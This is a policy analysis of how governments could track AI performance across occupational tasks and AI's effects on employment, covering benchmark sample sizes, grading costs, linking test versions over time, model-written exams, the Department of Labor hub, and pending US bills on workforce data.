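NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure has a larger margin of error, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but show no clear difference on the wider population. Governments usually need the second figure, because they want to know how well a model handles, for example, insurance letters in general.

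NIST also separates variation in scores between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem. Repeating tasks reduces the uncertainty from inconsistent answers, but only adding more tasks can reduce the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled.

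### How many tasks are enough?

If each task gets one grade and all tasks count equally, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error for a win rate is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of tasks. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation. At a win rate of 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 30), or about 18 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

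Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If ten of the 30 tasks each count three times as much as the others, the sample is only as informative as about 23 equally weighted tasks, and the margin of error grows to 21 percentage points.

Measuring change takes far more tasks, because both rounds have sampling error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level, an agency that draws new tasks each time needs roughly this many per round:

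n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a change of 5 percentage points from around 50%, that is 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 tasks. The table shows other sample sizes and their grading costs, using GDPval's figure of $86 per expert review.

| Tasks per round | Margin of error | Smallest change it can reliably detect | Grading cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | 36 points | $2,600 |
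| 100 | ±10 points | 20 points | $8,600 |
| 392 | ±5 points | 10 points | $34,000 |
| 1,570 | ±2.5 points | 5 points | $135,000 |

Grading one model on 1,570 tasks for each of the 831 occupations in the BLS exposure categories would cost about $112 million a round, at $86 a task. The true cost would probably be higher, because the $86 is based on median wages. The agency would also have to pay for the tasks. The work in an average GDPval task is worth $391, so 1,570 tasks for a single occupation would cost over $600,000.

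### Making the test affordable

An official test would save the most by aiming to detect only large changes. Detecting a 10-point change takes a quarter as many tasks as detecting a 5-point one, and is precise enough for an annual series while AI is improving as fast as it is now. GDPval's best score rose by 37 points in about nine months, and Mertens and colleagues found a slower trend of roughly 10 points in five quarters.

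Using the same tasks in both rounds also reduces the number of tasks needed. A hard task tends to lower both scores, so part of the sampling error cancels out when the agency subtracts one score from the other. The number needed falls to 1,570 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two rounds' results on the same task. If r is 0.3, the agency would need about 1,100 tasks, and grading would cost $95,000 instead of $135,000.

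Disagreement between graders limits this saving. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time when grading the same deliverable, which implies a correlation of about 0.42 between two experts' grades, under the same simple assumptions as before. Single grades of two different models' work would probably be less correlated.

Adding tasks improves precision more than adding grades per task. If grades on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, nine grades on each of 30 tasks would give a margin of error of 11 points, while one grade on each of 270 tasks would give 6 points for the same grading cost. But new tasks also cost money. If a task costs $391 and a grade costs $86, the most efficient number of grades per task at that correlation is √((391 ÷ 86) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3)), or about three. That number falls if the agency reuses each task for several years.

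Finally, the agency could publish scores for groups of similar occupations. Ten groups would fit the OECD's preference for five to ten measures. With 392 tasks in each group, the agency would need 3,920 tasks, and grading would cost about $337,000 per model. If each year it tested four models and replaced a quarter of the tasks, it would spend about $1.35 million on grading and $380,000 on new tasks. Having a second practitioner do each new task would cost another $380,000. The total would be about $2.1 million a year, not counting staff, task reviews, computing and the initial cost of building the set. The Senate bill would spend $7 million, or $1.4 million a year, on developing benchmarks, not on running them.

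Grouping occupations hides the differences between them, and this matters most for career guidance. Statistical models like those NIST describes could estimate each occupation's score partly from its own few tasks and partly from its group's results. These estimates are more precise than scores based on the few tasks alone, but they depend on the occupations in a group being alike, so the agency should label the estimates as modelled.

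### Replacing tasks without breaking the series

An agency has to replace some of its tasks regularly, because tasks leak and work changes. School tests have faced this problem for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils for the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). NCES publishes nearly a third of the questions after most assessments, according to its *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* (2017). Each new assessment typically combines new questions with some from earlier years, as NCES's *Scale Composition by Item Type for New and Trend Blocks* explains. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, also reuses secret questions from round to round.

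When a school test repeats some questions from the previous round, those questions show whether a change in the average score comes from the pupils or from the new questions. If pupils do as well as before on the old questions but worse on the new ones, the new questions are probably harder. This comparison is called linking. A test of AI could replace a quarter of its tasks each year, so that three-quarters overlap with the previous round.

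When statistical offices update the basket of goods in a consumer price index, they price the old and new baskets for the same period, then scale the new series so that it continues from the old one. An AI agency could likewise run the same models on the old and new sets of tasks.

Success rates need a different calculation from prices because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a group of models averages 70% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones. The next year, a better model scores 92% on the new tasks. Adding the 10-point difference would give 102% on the old scale, and multiplying by 70 ÷ 60 would give 107%. Scaling the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, works better. The group's odds were 2.33 on the old tasks and 1.5 on the new ones, so the agency multiplies the new model's odds of 11.5 by 2.33 ÷ 1.5. The result is about 17.9, which converts to a success rate of about 95% on the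 old scale.

Linking scores from the old and new versions of a test is in one respect easier with AI than with pupils. When NAEP's design changes, one random group of pupils can take the old version and a similar group the new one. A single AI model can take both versions without getting tired or remembering the first, provided the testers start it afresh each time. But companies withdraw old models from their servers, so the agency should include open-weight models that it can store and run again years later.

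Grading also needs to be comparable from year to year, because experts may expect more from a report once they are used to good AI work. The agency can check whether graders have become stricter by mixing some of last year's deliverables, unlabeled, into this year's.

Small errors in linking one version of a test to the next add up. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, nine links in a row have a combined standard error of 6 points. NAEP's main test follows changes in what schools teach, and when it adopted a new science framework in 2009, its science results were no longer comparable with earlier ones. For its longest comparisons, NAEP uses a separate long-term test, which goes back to 1971 in reading. An AI agency could likewise keep a small, secret set of tasks unchanged for many years.

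Running two tests is expensive. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* considers how the main test could replace the long-term one without losing the trend. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) argues for revising a test's content gradually instead of periodically starting a new trend. Gradual revision seems right for job tasks too, because most occupations change a little every year.

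Some tasks will be faulty. NAEP occasionally drops a question because pupils who do well on the rest of the test are more likely to get it wrong than weaker pupils, according to NCES's *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments*. An agency could look for tasks on which generally stronger models do worse than weaker ones. It should have an expert check each task before removing it, because the stronger models may really be worse at it.

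### When models reach the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, they become less informative about progress. A rise from 95% to 97% removes two-fifths of the failures, but detecting it reliably would take about 1,500 tasks a round. At that stage the agency should report how often AI fails and how serious the failures are.

An official test of occupations shouldn't replace easy tasks with harder ones when AI scores approach the maximum, as benchmark designers usually do. Suppose AI can do 90 of an occupation's 100 tasks, and the agency swaps those 90 for harder ones. The score might fall to 50% although neither the AI nor the job has changed. Routine letters belong in the sample for as long as adjusters write them, and a score of 98% on such tasks is an important finding for a training ministry.

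The agency could track the most advanced models in a separate series, using harder and longer tasks or the comparisons with strong older models that Patwardhan and colleagues suggest.

### Letting models write and grade the test

A much cheaper approach is to have AI write and mark the tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried this in *Self-Building Benchmarks* for 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and management.

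For each O\*NET task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first listed the materials and tools that an exam would need. The researchers kept tasks that needed only text and data and no tools. This left 149 of 2,058 core tasks, or 7%. Another 1,174 tasks needed some combination of function calls, computer use and web browsing. Today's agents can do all three, so the method could probably cover far more tasks now.

A model then wrote each exam in six steps: an overview, instructions, made-up materials such as a company's accounts, rules for submitting answers, an answer key, and a script to mark the answers automatically. The same model checked whether the exam made sense, and the answer key had to score at least 99% when marked by the script. Claude produced valid exams for 83% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78% and OpenAI's o3 for 16%.

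Thirteen models took the exams, and the best had median scores of nearly 80%. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5%, a gain of 26 points. But much of this gain came from following the submission format. About 34% of the 2024 models' submissions were invalid, compared with 5% for the 2025 models. If invalid submissions scored zero, as the published medians suggest, the averages for valid submissions were about 62% and 70%, a gain of only about 8 points.

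The main objection is that the method is circular. If the model that writes an accounting exam calculates depreciation incorrectly, its answer key will be wrong, its script will give the wrong answer full marks, and the exam will pass the check. A model that calculates depreciation correctly will then lose marks.

To see whether models did better on their own exams, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler compared scores on 13 tasks for which all three models had written a valid exam. The table shows the averages.

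| Exam written by | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 |

Only o3 had a clear advantage on its own exams, and Gemini came last on the exams it wrote. With only 13 tasks, this is weak evidence on whether models do better on exams they wrote. Scores depended much more on which model wrote the exam. The three models averaged 68 on Gemini's exams and 30 on o3's, although both sets covered the same 13 tasks. If an agency switched to a newer exam writer, scores could therefore rise or fall sharply even if AI's ability to do the work hadn't changed.

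No people took the exams, so a score of 75% can't show whether AI is better or worse than an accountant. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Models averaged 12.9% on calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses, but 81.0% on calculating a customer's subtotal, taxes and shipping. The first task may be harder for AI, or its exam may be faulty.

The researchers suggest having experts check a random sample of exams and paying freelancers to take them. The first check is affordable, since examining 60 randomly chosen exams at $86 each would cost about $5,200. If the experts found no faults, an agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the exams were faulty. Until someone has done such checks, model-written exams are best used as drafts for practitioners to correct, or as a quick way to spot large changes between official rounds.

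## Who could run official tracking, and with what data and powers?

No existing institution has everything needed to track AI's performance and use across job tasks. Statistical agencies know how to sample occupations and can keep companies' data confidential, but they don't test AI models, while the government bodies that do test them don't specialise in labour statistics. Dividing the work between them is probably best. The United States has so far chosen a joint hub in its Department of Labor. As of early December 2026, the hub doesn't appear to have published any findings.

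### Five possible homes

A statistical agency is the natural choice to own the sample and publish the series. BLS and the Census Bureau already classify occupations, survey firms about AI and protect confidential records. Their main weakness is exposure to political interference. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in summer 2025 and accused her without evidence of rigging data, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). Economists of different political views warned that interference could damage confidence in the figures. The Senate confirmed a longtime BLS economist, Brett Matsumoto, as commissioner in August 2026.

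The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute have the technical staff and developer contacts to test new models. Their published work focuses on security, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack, and neither appears to have published scores by occupation. NIST's work on secret test data and margins of error would also apply to job tasks. But developers may hesitate to give customer records to a body that also judges whether their models are dangerous.

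The OECD has done more than any other official body to compare AI's abilities with the demands of jobs, through its capability indicators and exposure measure. It could give countries a common test and split the cost among them. But it would still depend on national governments for employment records, and it can't compel an AI company to supply anything.

The cheapest option is for an agency to check private indexes and endorse those that meet its standards. BLS has done part of this by building its exposure categories from five outside sources, but it didn't audit the records behind them.

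The table gives rough judgements of these options.

| Institution | Independence | Expertise | Access to models | Confidentiality | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Strong by tradition, under strain in the US | Sampling and occupations | Would have to buy or negotiate it | Strongest | Moderate |
| AI testing body | Part of government, works closely with developers | Running and testing models | Best | Depends on agreements with developers | Moderate |
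| Joint hub | Depends on who leads it | Could combine both kinds | Through its members | Depends on which member holds the data | Low if members lend staff |
| OECD | Not under any single government | Comparing countries | As a customer or by agreement | Little access to national records | Shared |
| Endorsed private indexes | Weakest, as companies measure their own products | AI use | Companies have their own | Companies keep the raw data | Lowest |

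A statistical agency could sample the tasks, a testing body could run the models on them, and the agency could publish the results. This division would keep confidential records of who uses a model separate from its test scores, which don't need to be secret if anyone can buy the model.

### The Research Hub so far

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Hub is supposed to publish regular analyses and plan for different levels of AI impact. The department intended to launch it in January, presumably 2026, according to the department's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. In late April 2026, the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, promised a launch in "the coming months" (FedScoop's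 *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026)).

By July the Hub had a website, the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*, which still described the Hub's work in the future tense. The site lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Walmart and the payroll company UKG. Anthropic and ADP aren't on the list, although BLS uses Anthropic's records in the exposure categories and ADP's payroll records are the basis of the best-known study of young workers. No labour unions are listed either, although Stockton had called them a "really important stakeholder".

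In August the acting labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, told Axios that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies and would make the findings public. "The government does not have the data," he said. He also expects AI to help workers more than it replaces them. He may be right, but that expectation is a reason to let BLS, rather than the secretary's office, decide what the Hub publishes and when.

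The Hub doesn't need a new law, but Congress could give it a firmer basis. The U.S. Senate's AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require the department to establish it within 90 days and would end that requirement after four years. The bill would give the Hub no new money, but the Hub could draw on existing training and research budgets, including that of BLS.

The bill would also let companies lend employees to the Hub, with or without repayment. This would bring in people who understand AI usage records, but an AI company could be paying someone who helps measure the company's effect on jobs. Those employees should at least stay out of decisions about which of their employer's figures to use.

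Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper were still urging colleagues to support the bill at a hearing on 29 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). A June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also create the Hub, according to Goldschlag. Neither appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

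### What the senators asked for

In spring 2026, nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley wrote to BLS, the Department of Labor and the Census Bureau asking for better data on AI and jobs. They were following up on Congress's instruction, attached to the 2026 budget, that BLS track AI's effects, including job loss and creation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes the three surveys the senators wanted to use.

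The foundation, a think tank, would add three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey: whether people used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Because the survey also records employment, hours and pay, researchers could compare AI users with non-users directly instead of guessing from exposure scores.

The senators also named the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades. A new group of young people will join in 2027, and BLS is testing the questionnaire this year. If the questionnaire leaves out AI, BLS can't go back later to collect the missing first-round data.

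The third survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, collects the number of people businesses hired and lost each month. The senators suggested asking how many of those changes were due to AI, and in which occupations. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, too few to describe hundreds of occupations, and a longer form could lead fewer to respond. The foundation and Goldschlag would rather get occupation data from records employers already have to file.

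The agencies have not yet done most of this. BLS's main step since the letter has been its July proposal to ask about AI in the American Time Use Survey, which wasn't one of the three surveys.

### Adding occupations to job records

Nearly all American employers send their state a quarterly record of what they paid each worker, which the state uses to run unemployment insurance. Under agreements with the states, the Census Bureau combines these records into the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a series on employment, hiring and earnings. The series doesn't include occupations, so it can't show whether insurers are hiring adjusters or accountants.

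Goldschlag proposes two ways to fill the gap. In one, the Census Bureau could take occupations from income tax returns and match them to each person's job record. A team of government and academic researchers has already extracted occupations from returns on a large scale. This would place no new burden on employers, but a return lists only one occupation for the whole year, so it could miss a mid-year move from claims work to sales.

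Alternatively, employers could report occupations in the quarterly records, as Washington state has begun to require. The data would be more current, but payroll titles such as "associate II" don't match official categories, and each state sets its own rules. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that the federal government require this reporting, pay for it, or write standards that states can adopt. A House committee's draft budget for 2027 recommends that the Department of Labor develop such standards.

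Tax returns look like the better short-term choice because they don't depend on dozens of states changing their systems, but employers' reports would be better in the long run. Neither would cover everyone. Unemployment insurance records generally leave out self-employed people, including many freelancers like those whose projects make up the Remote Labor Index. At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked Congress for a timely measure of new one-person businesses, which would fill part of this gap.

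### Linking AI use to hiring

Knowing the occupation still doesn't show whether an employer uses AI. Goldschlag recommends linking firms' answers to the two Census business surveys with the quarterly job records. Researchers could then compare hiring and departures between firms that use AI and firms that don't, eventually by occupation.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead because the adopters were already different. In earlier surveys they tended to be larger, more productive and better paying. Suppose employment grew by 5% at future adopters and 1% at other firms before any of them used AI, then by 3% and 1% afterward. The later figures alone would make AI appear to add 2 points, but the adopters' lead has shrunk from 4 points to 2, so AI may be slowing their hiring. Linked records go back many years, so researchers can compare growth before and after adoption.

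Goldschlag's most ambitious recommendation concerns the AI companies' own customer lists. In outline, an agreement might work like this:

1. An AI company gives the Census Bureau a list of its business customers and how much each one buys.
2. Census staff match the customers to the Bureau's register of employers, as they already do with businesses named on patents.
3. They replace the names with code numbers and join the list to the job records.
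4. The Bureau publishes totals for groups large enough to hide any single firm.

Customer lists would be a better measure of how heavily a firm uses AI than a yes-or-no survey question. But they would miss AI that employees use through personal accounts and AI built into other software. With only one supplier's list, the Bureau would count other suppliers' customers as firms without AI, so it would need lists from most of the large suppliers.

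Goldschlag also wants AI companies to use one standard method to turn conversations into task statistics, with help from statistical agencies. This would remove some of the disagreement between Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's figures, but not all of it, because the companies have different users.

### The law that makes linking possible

An AI company is unlikely to hand over its customer list if a competitor, a journalist or a prosecutor could obtain it. The main American protection is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. When an agency collects data under this law with a promise of confidentiality, it may use the data only for statistical purposes, which means describing or analysing groups without identifying anyone in them. It can't pass identifiable data to officials for regulation or law enforcement unless the supplier consents. An employee who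 knowingly discloses such data faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Census Bureau also has its own confidentiality law, with similar penalties.

The PREPARE Act would give the same protection to data that companies supply voluntarily. It would also exempt the data from freedom-of-information requests and forbid its use in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases.

Because of this protection, an insurance regulator that suspected a company of wrongly refusing claims couldn't use the linked data to investigate it. The regulator would have to demand the company's records under insurance law or commission its own test. A single programme therefore can't collect confidential data for statistics and also supply evidence against particular firms, which is another reason to keep the testing body and the statistical agency separate.

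Other laws limit data linking. Tax records have their own strict rules, so the Census Bureau needs approval to use them for a new purpose. States must agree to the use of their wage records. Goldschlag acknowledges that some of the recommendations would require Congress or the agencies to lift barriers to data sharing.

### Voluntary or compulsory supply?

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and employment in the year to mid-March 2026. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced another, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, in April. The table compares three ways to get data from companies. Details of the bill that would make reporting compulsory come from the National Law Review.

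| Bill | Who would supply data | Compulsory? | What they would supply | What the government could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (data-sharing programme) | AI developers, firms that use AI, other private bodies | No | Anonymised data on AI adoption and use | Statistics only, published at least every six months |
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and their contract customers | No | Totals by broad activity, place and age group | Public database and yearly report, without naming suppliers |
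| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers | Yes | AI's effects on their jobs, with industry codes | Quarterly reports, published with the underlying data |

None of the three would force AI companies to supply usage records. The compulsory bill covers what employers report about AI's effect on their jobs. Those reports may be biased, since a firm might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or leave out AI's role to avoid bad publicity. Accurate reporting also gets harder over time, because a firm that has reorganised around AI can't easily tell which changes AI caused.

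The PREPARE Act would also require employers that already have to give notice of mass layoffs to state whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. This would miss jobs that disappear through reduced hiring, as in the ADP records.

The Workforce Transparency Act sensibly calls for usage data on broad activities such as writing and coding, which Bick and colleagues think chat records measure best. But companies could submit only data at least 91 days old. The compulsory bill's reports would already be public by then, because the department would have to publish them within 60 days of each quarter's end.

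The Census Bureau can't match a customer to its job records without knowing which firm it is, and neither voluntary bill seems to provide that information. The Workforce Transparency Act forbids companies to submit anything specific to an employer or customer, and the PREPARE Act refers to anonymised data. Congress could solve this by letting companies give identifiable customer lists to a statistical agency under the confidentiality law, and asking for anonymised totals everywhere else.

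Voluntary supply also lets companies choose what they share. The Workforce Transparency Act excludes anything a provider's contracts forbid it to disclose, which could remove much of the business use a labour ministry most wants to see. The government couldn't treat a company worse for refusing to share data. It could go to court to stop a knowing and wilful misrepresentation, but a company could change its product or how it classifies conversations without misrepresenting anything.

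A company's withdrawal would be just as awkward. Suppose two AI companies supply equal amounts of data, and coding makes up 40% of use at one and 5% at the other, so the published figure is 22.5%. If the first company withdraws, the figure drops to 5%, although nobody has changed how they work. The public couldn't tell which company had left, because the bill forbids attributing data to suppliers. An agency could reduce the problem by measuring change only among companies that supplied data in both periods, and by asking for several months' notice of any withdrawal or change of method.

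A law requiring companies to supply data would prevent selective withdrawal and cover companies that would rather not take part. However, it would probably take years to pass and survive legal challenges, and it would give companies a reason to keep fewer records. Rules written for today's chatbots might also work poorly once most use comes from agents that work without a conversation.

The best compromise seems to be a small set of compulsory reporting requirements alongside a larger voluntary programme. AI providers might have to report only how many business customers they have and how much those customers use their services, by industry. There is a precedent for compulsory reporting by AI buyers. Goldschlag notes that the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which firms must answer by law, was due to include a question about AI spending in its 2025 edition. Those answers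 would help show which industries are missing from voluntary data, but they will arrive late. In mid-2026, the survey's latest results were for 2023.

### Who would pay, and who would answer?

Agencies that are short of money and staff can't easily take on another task. The PREPARE Act would authorise $53.5 million over five years across all its programmes, or about $10.7 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The largest item is $18 million for employment forecasts, while benchmarks and data sharing would get $7 million each.

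Hiring would be difficult even with these sums. The bill would allow up to 20 AI and data experts at once and pay them up to the top of the ordinary federal scale, more than $160,000 a year, but AI companies pay such people far more. The bill's $6 million for hiring them would cover only about seven to nine people at the top federal rate.

These budgets are too small to fund everything in the bill but large enough for a modest start. Testing ten groups of occupations would cost roughly $2 million a year before staff and set-up costs, or about a fifth of the annual total. The bigger danger is that the Hub would take money from existing surveys. Response rates to BLS surveys have fallen sharply, and a new AI series would not be worth having less reliable employment figures, since researchers need those figures to interpret it.

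Low response rates can distort results even when the sample is large. Suppose 18% of firms use AI, and 15% of those firms answer a survey, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 firms surveyed, 27 users and 82 non-users would reply, giving an estimate that about 25% of firms use AI, and doubling the sample wouldn't correct it.

Linking survey responses to administrative records would partly correct for firms that don't reply, because the Census Bureau knows their size, industry and employment history. If large firms reply more often, the Bureau can give their answers less weight. It can't correct for a difference in AI use between firms that reply and otherwise identical firms that don't. Wage records avoid this problem for employment data, because employers have to file them.

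### Can official figures keep up?

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators arrive so late that a government relying on them alone would often be describing the effects of AI models that firms had already replaced.

The parts of a tracking programme can work at different speeds. A testing body can score a new model within weeks. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass these reports to a national directory at least twice a month. Goldschlag proposes combining the directory with the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. If the records also included occupations, an agency could see a fall in hiring of claims adjusters within a couple of months.

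Figures published quickly need more revision, and revisions are politically damaging. Sonderling told Axios that a large downward revision to job growth in 2024 had "really hurt the credibility" of BLS. An agency could limit the damage by labeling early AI figures as provisional and publishing them with a revision schedule and a record of the size of past revisions.

Some slowness also helps, because employment trends take years to interpret. A consistent series that starts now will be more useful in 2030 than a better one started that year.

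### Private indexes and the official stamp

Governments could use the figures on AI use that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already publish, but private figures often describe a company's customers rather than the economy. The finance company Ramp, for example, tracks which of its business customers pay for AI. Its index reached 48% in February 2026, according to Goldschlag, when the Census Bureau's figure was 18%. A ministry that treated Ramp's figure as a national one would overestimate adoption nearly threefold, although part of the gap may exist because the two sources measure different things.

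A company can also stop publishing its index if it becomes unprofitable or embarrassing. Governments should use private indexes as early signals and not base budgets on them. An agency could make them more useful by checking each company's classifier against human-labelled conversations, comparing the results with a national survey, and publishing the differences.

Official approval could make unreliable figures more harmful. Under the PREPARE Act, states would have to consider the new forecasts when they update their lists of in-demand occupations, which guide how training money is spent. The Department of Labor would also have to report on how to use the new data and benchmarks when choosing which training programmes get grants. A college could then lose a course because of a poor estimate for one occupation.

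The bill contains a good safeguard, but it covers only the forecasts. Each forecast must give a range for employment in an occupation two, four and eight years ahead. Once the official employment data arrive, the department must score the forecast for accuracy and compare it with a simple alternative, such as an extension of the past trend. Everyone could then see whether the official forecasts did better than the trend.

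An agency could hold its AI performance scores to a similar standard. It could label them experimental at first and record in advance which outcomes it expects them to predict, such as how often employers in an occupation accept AI's work without redoing it. It would drop the label only after the scores had predicted those outcomes for several years.
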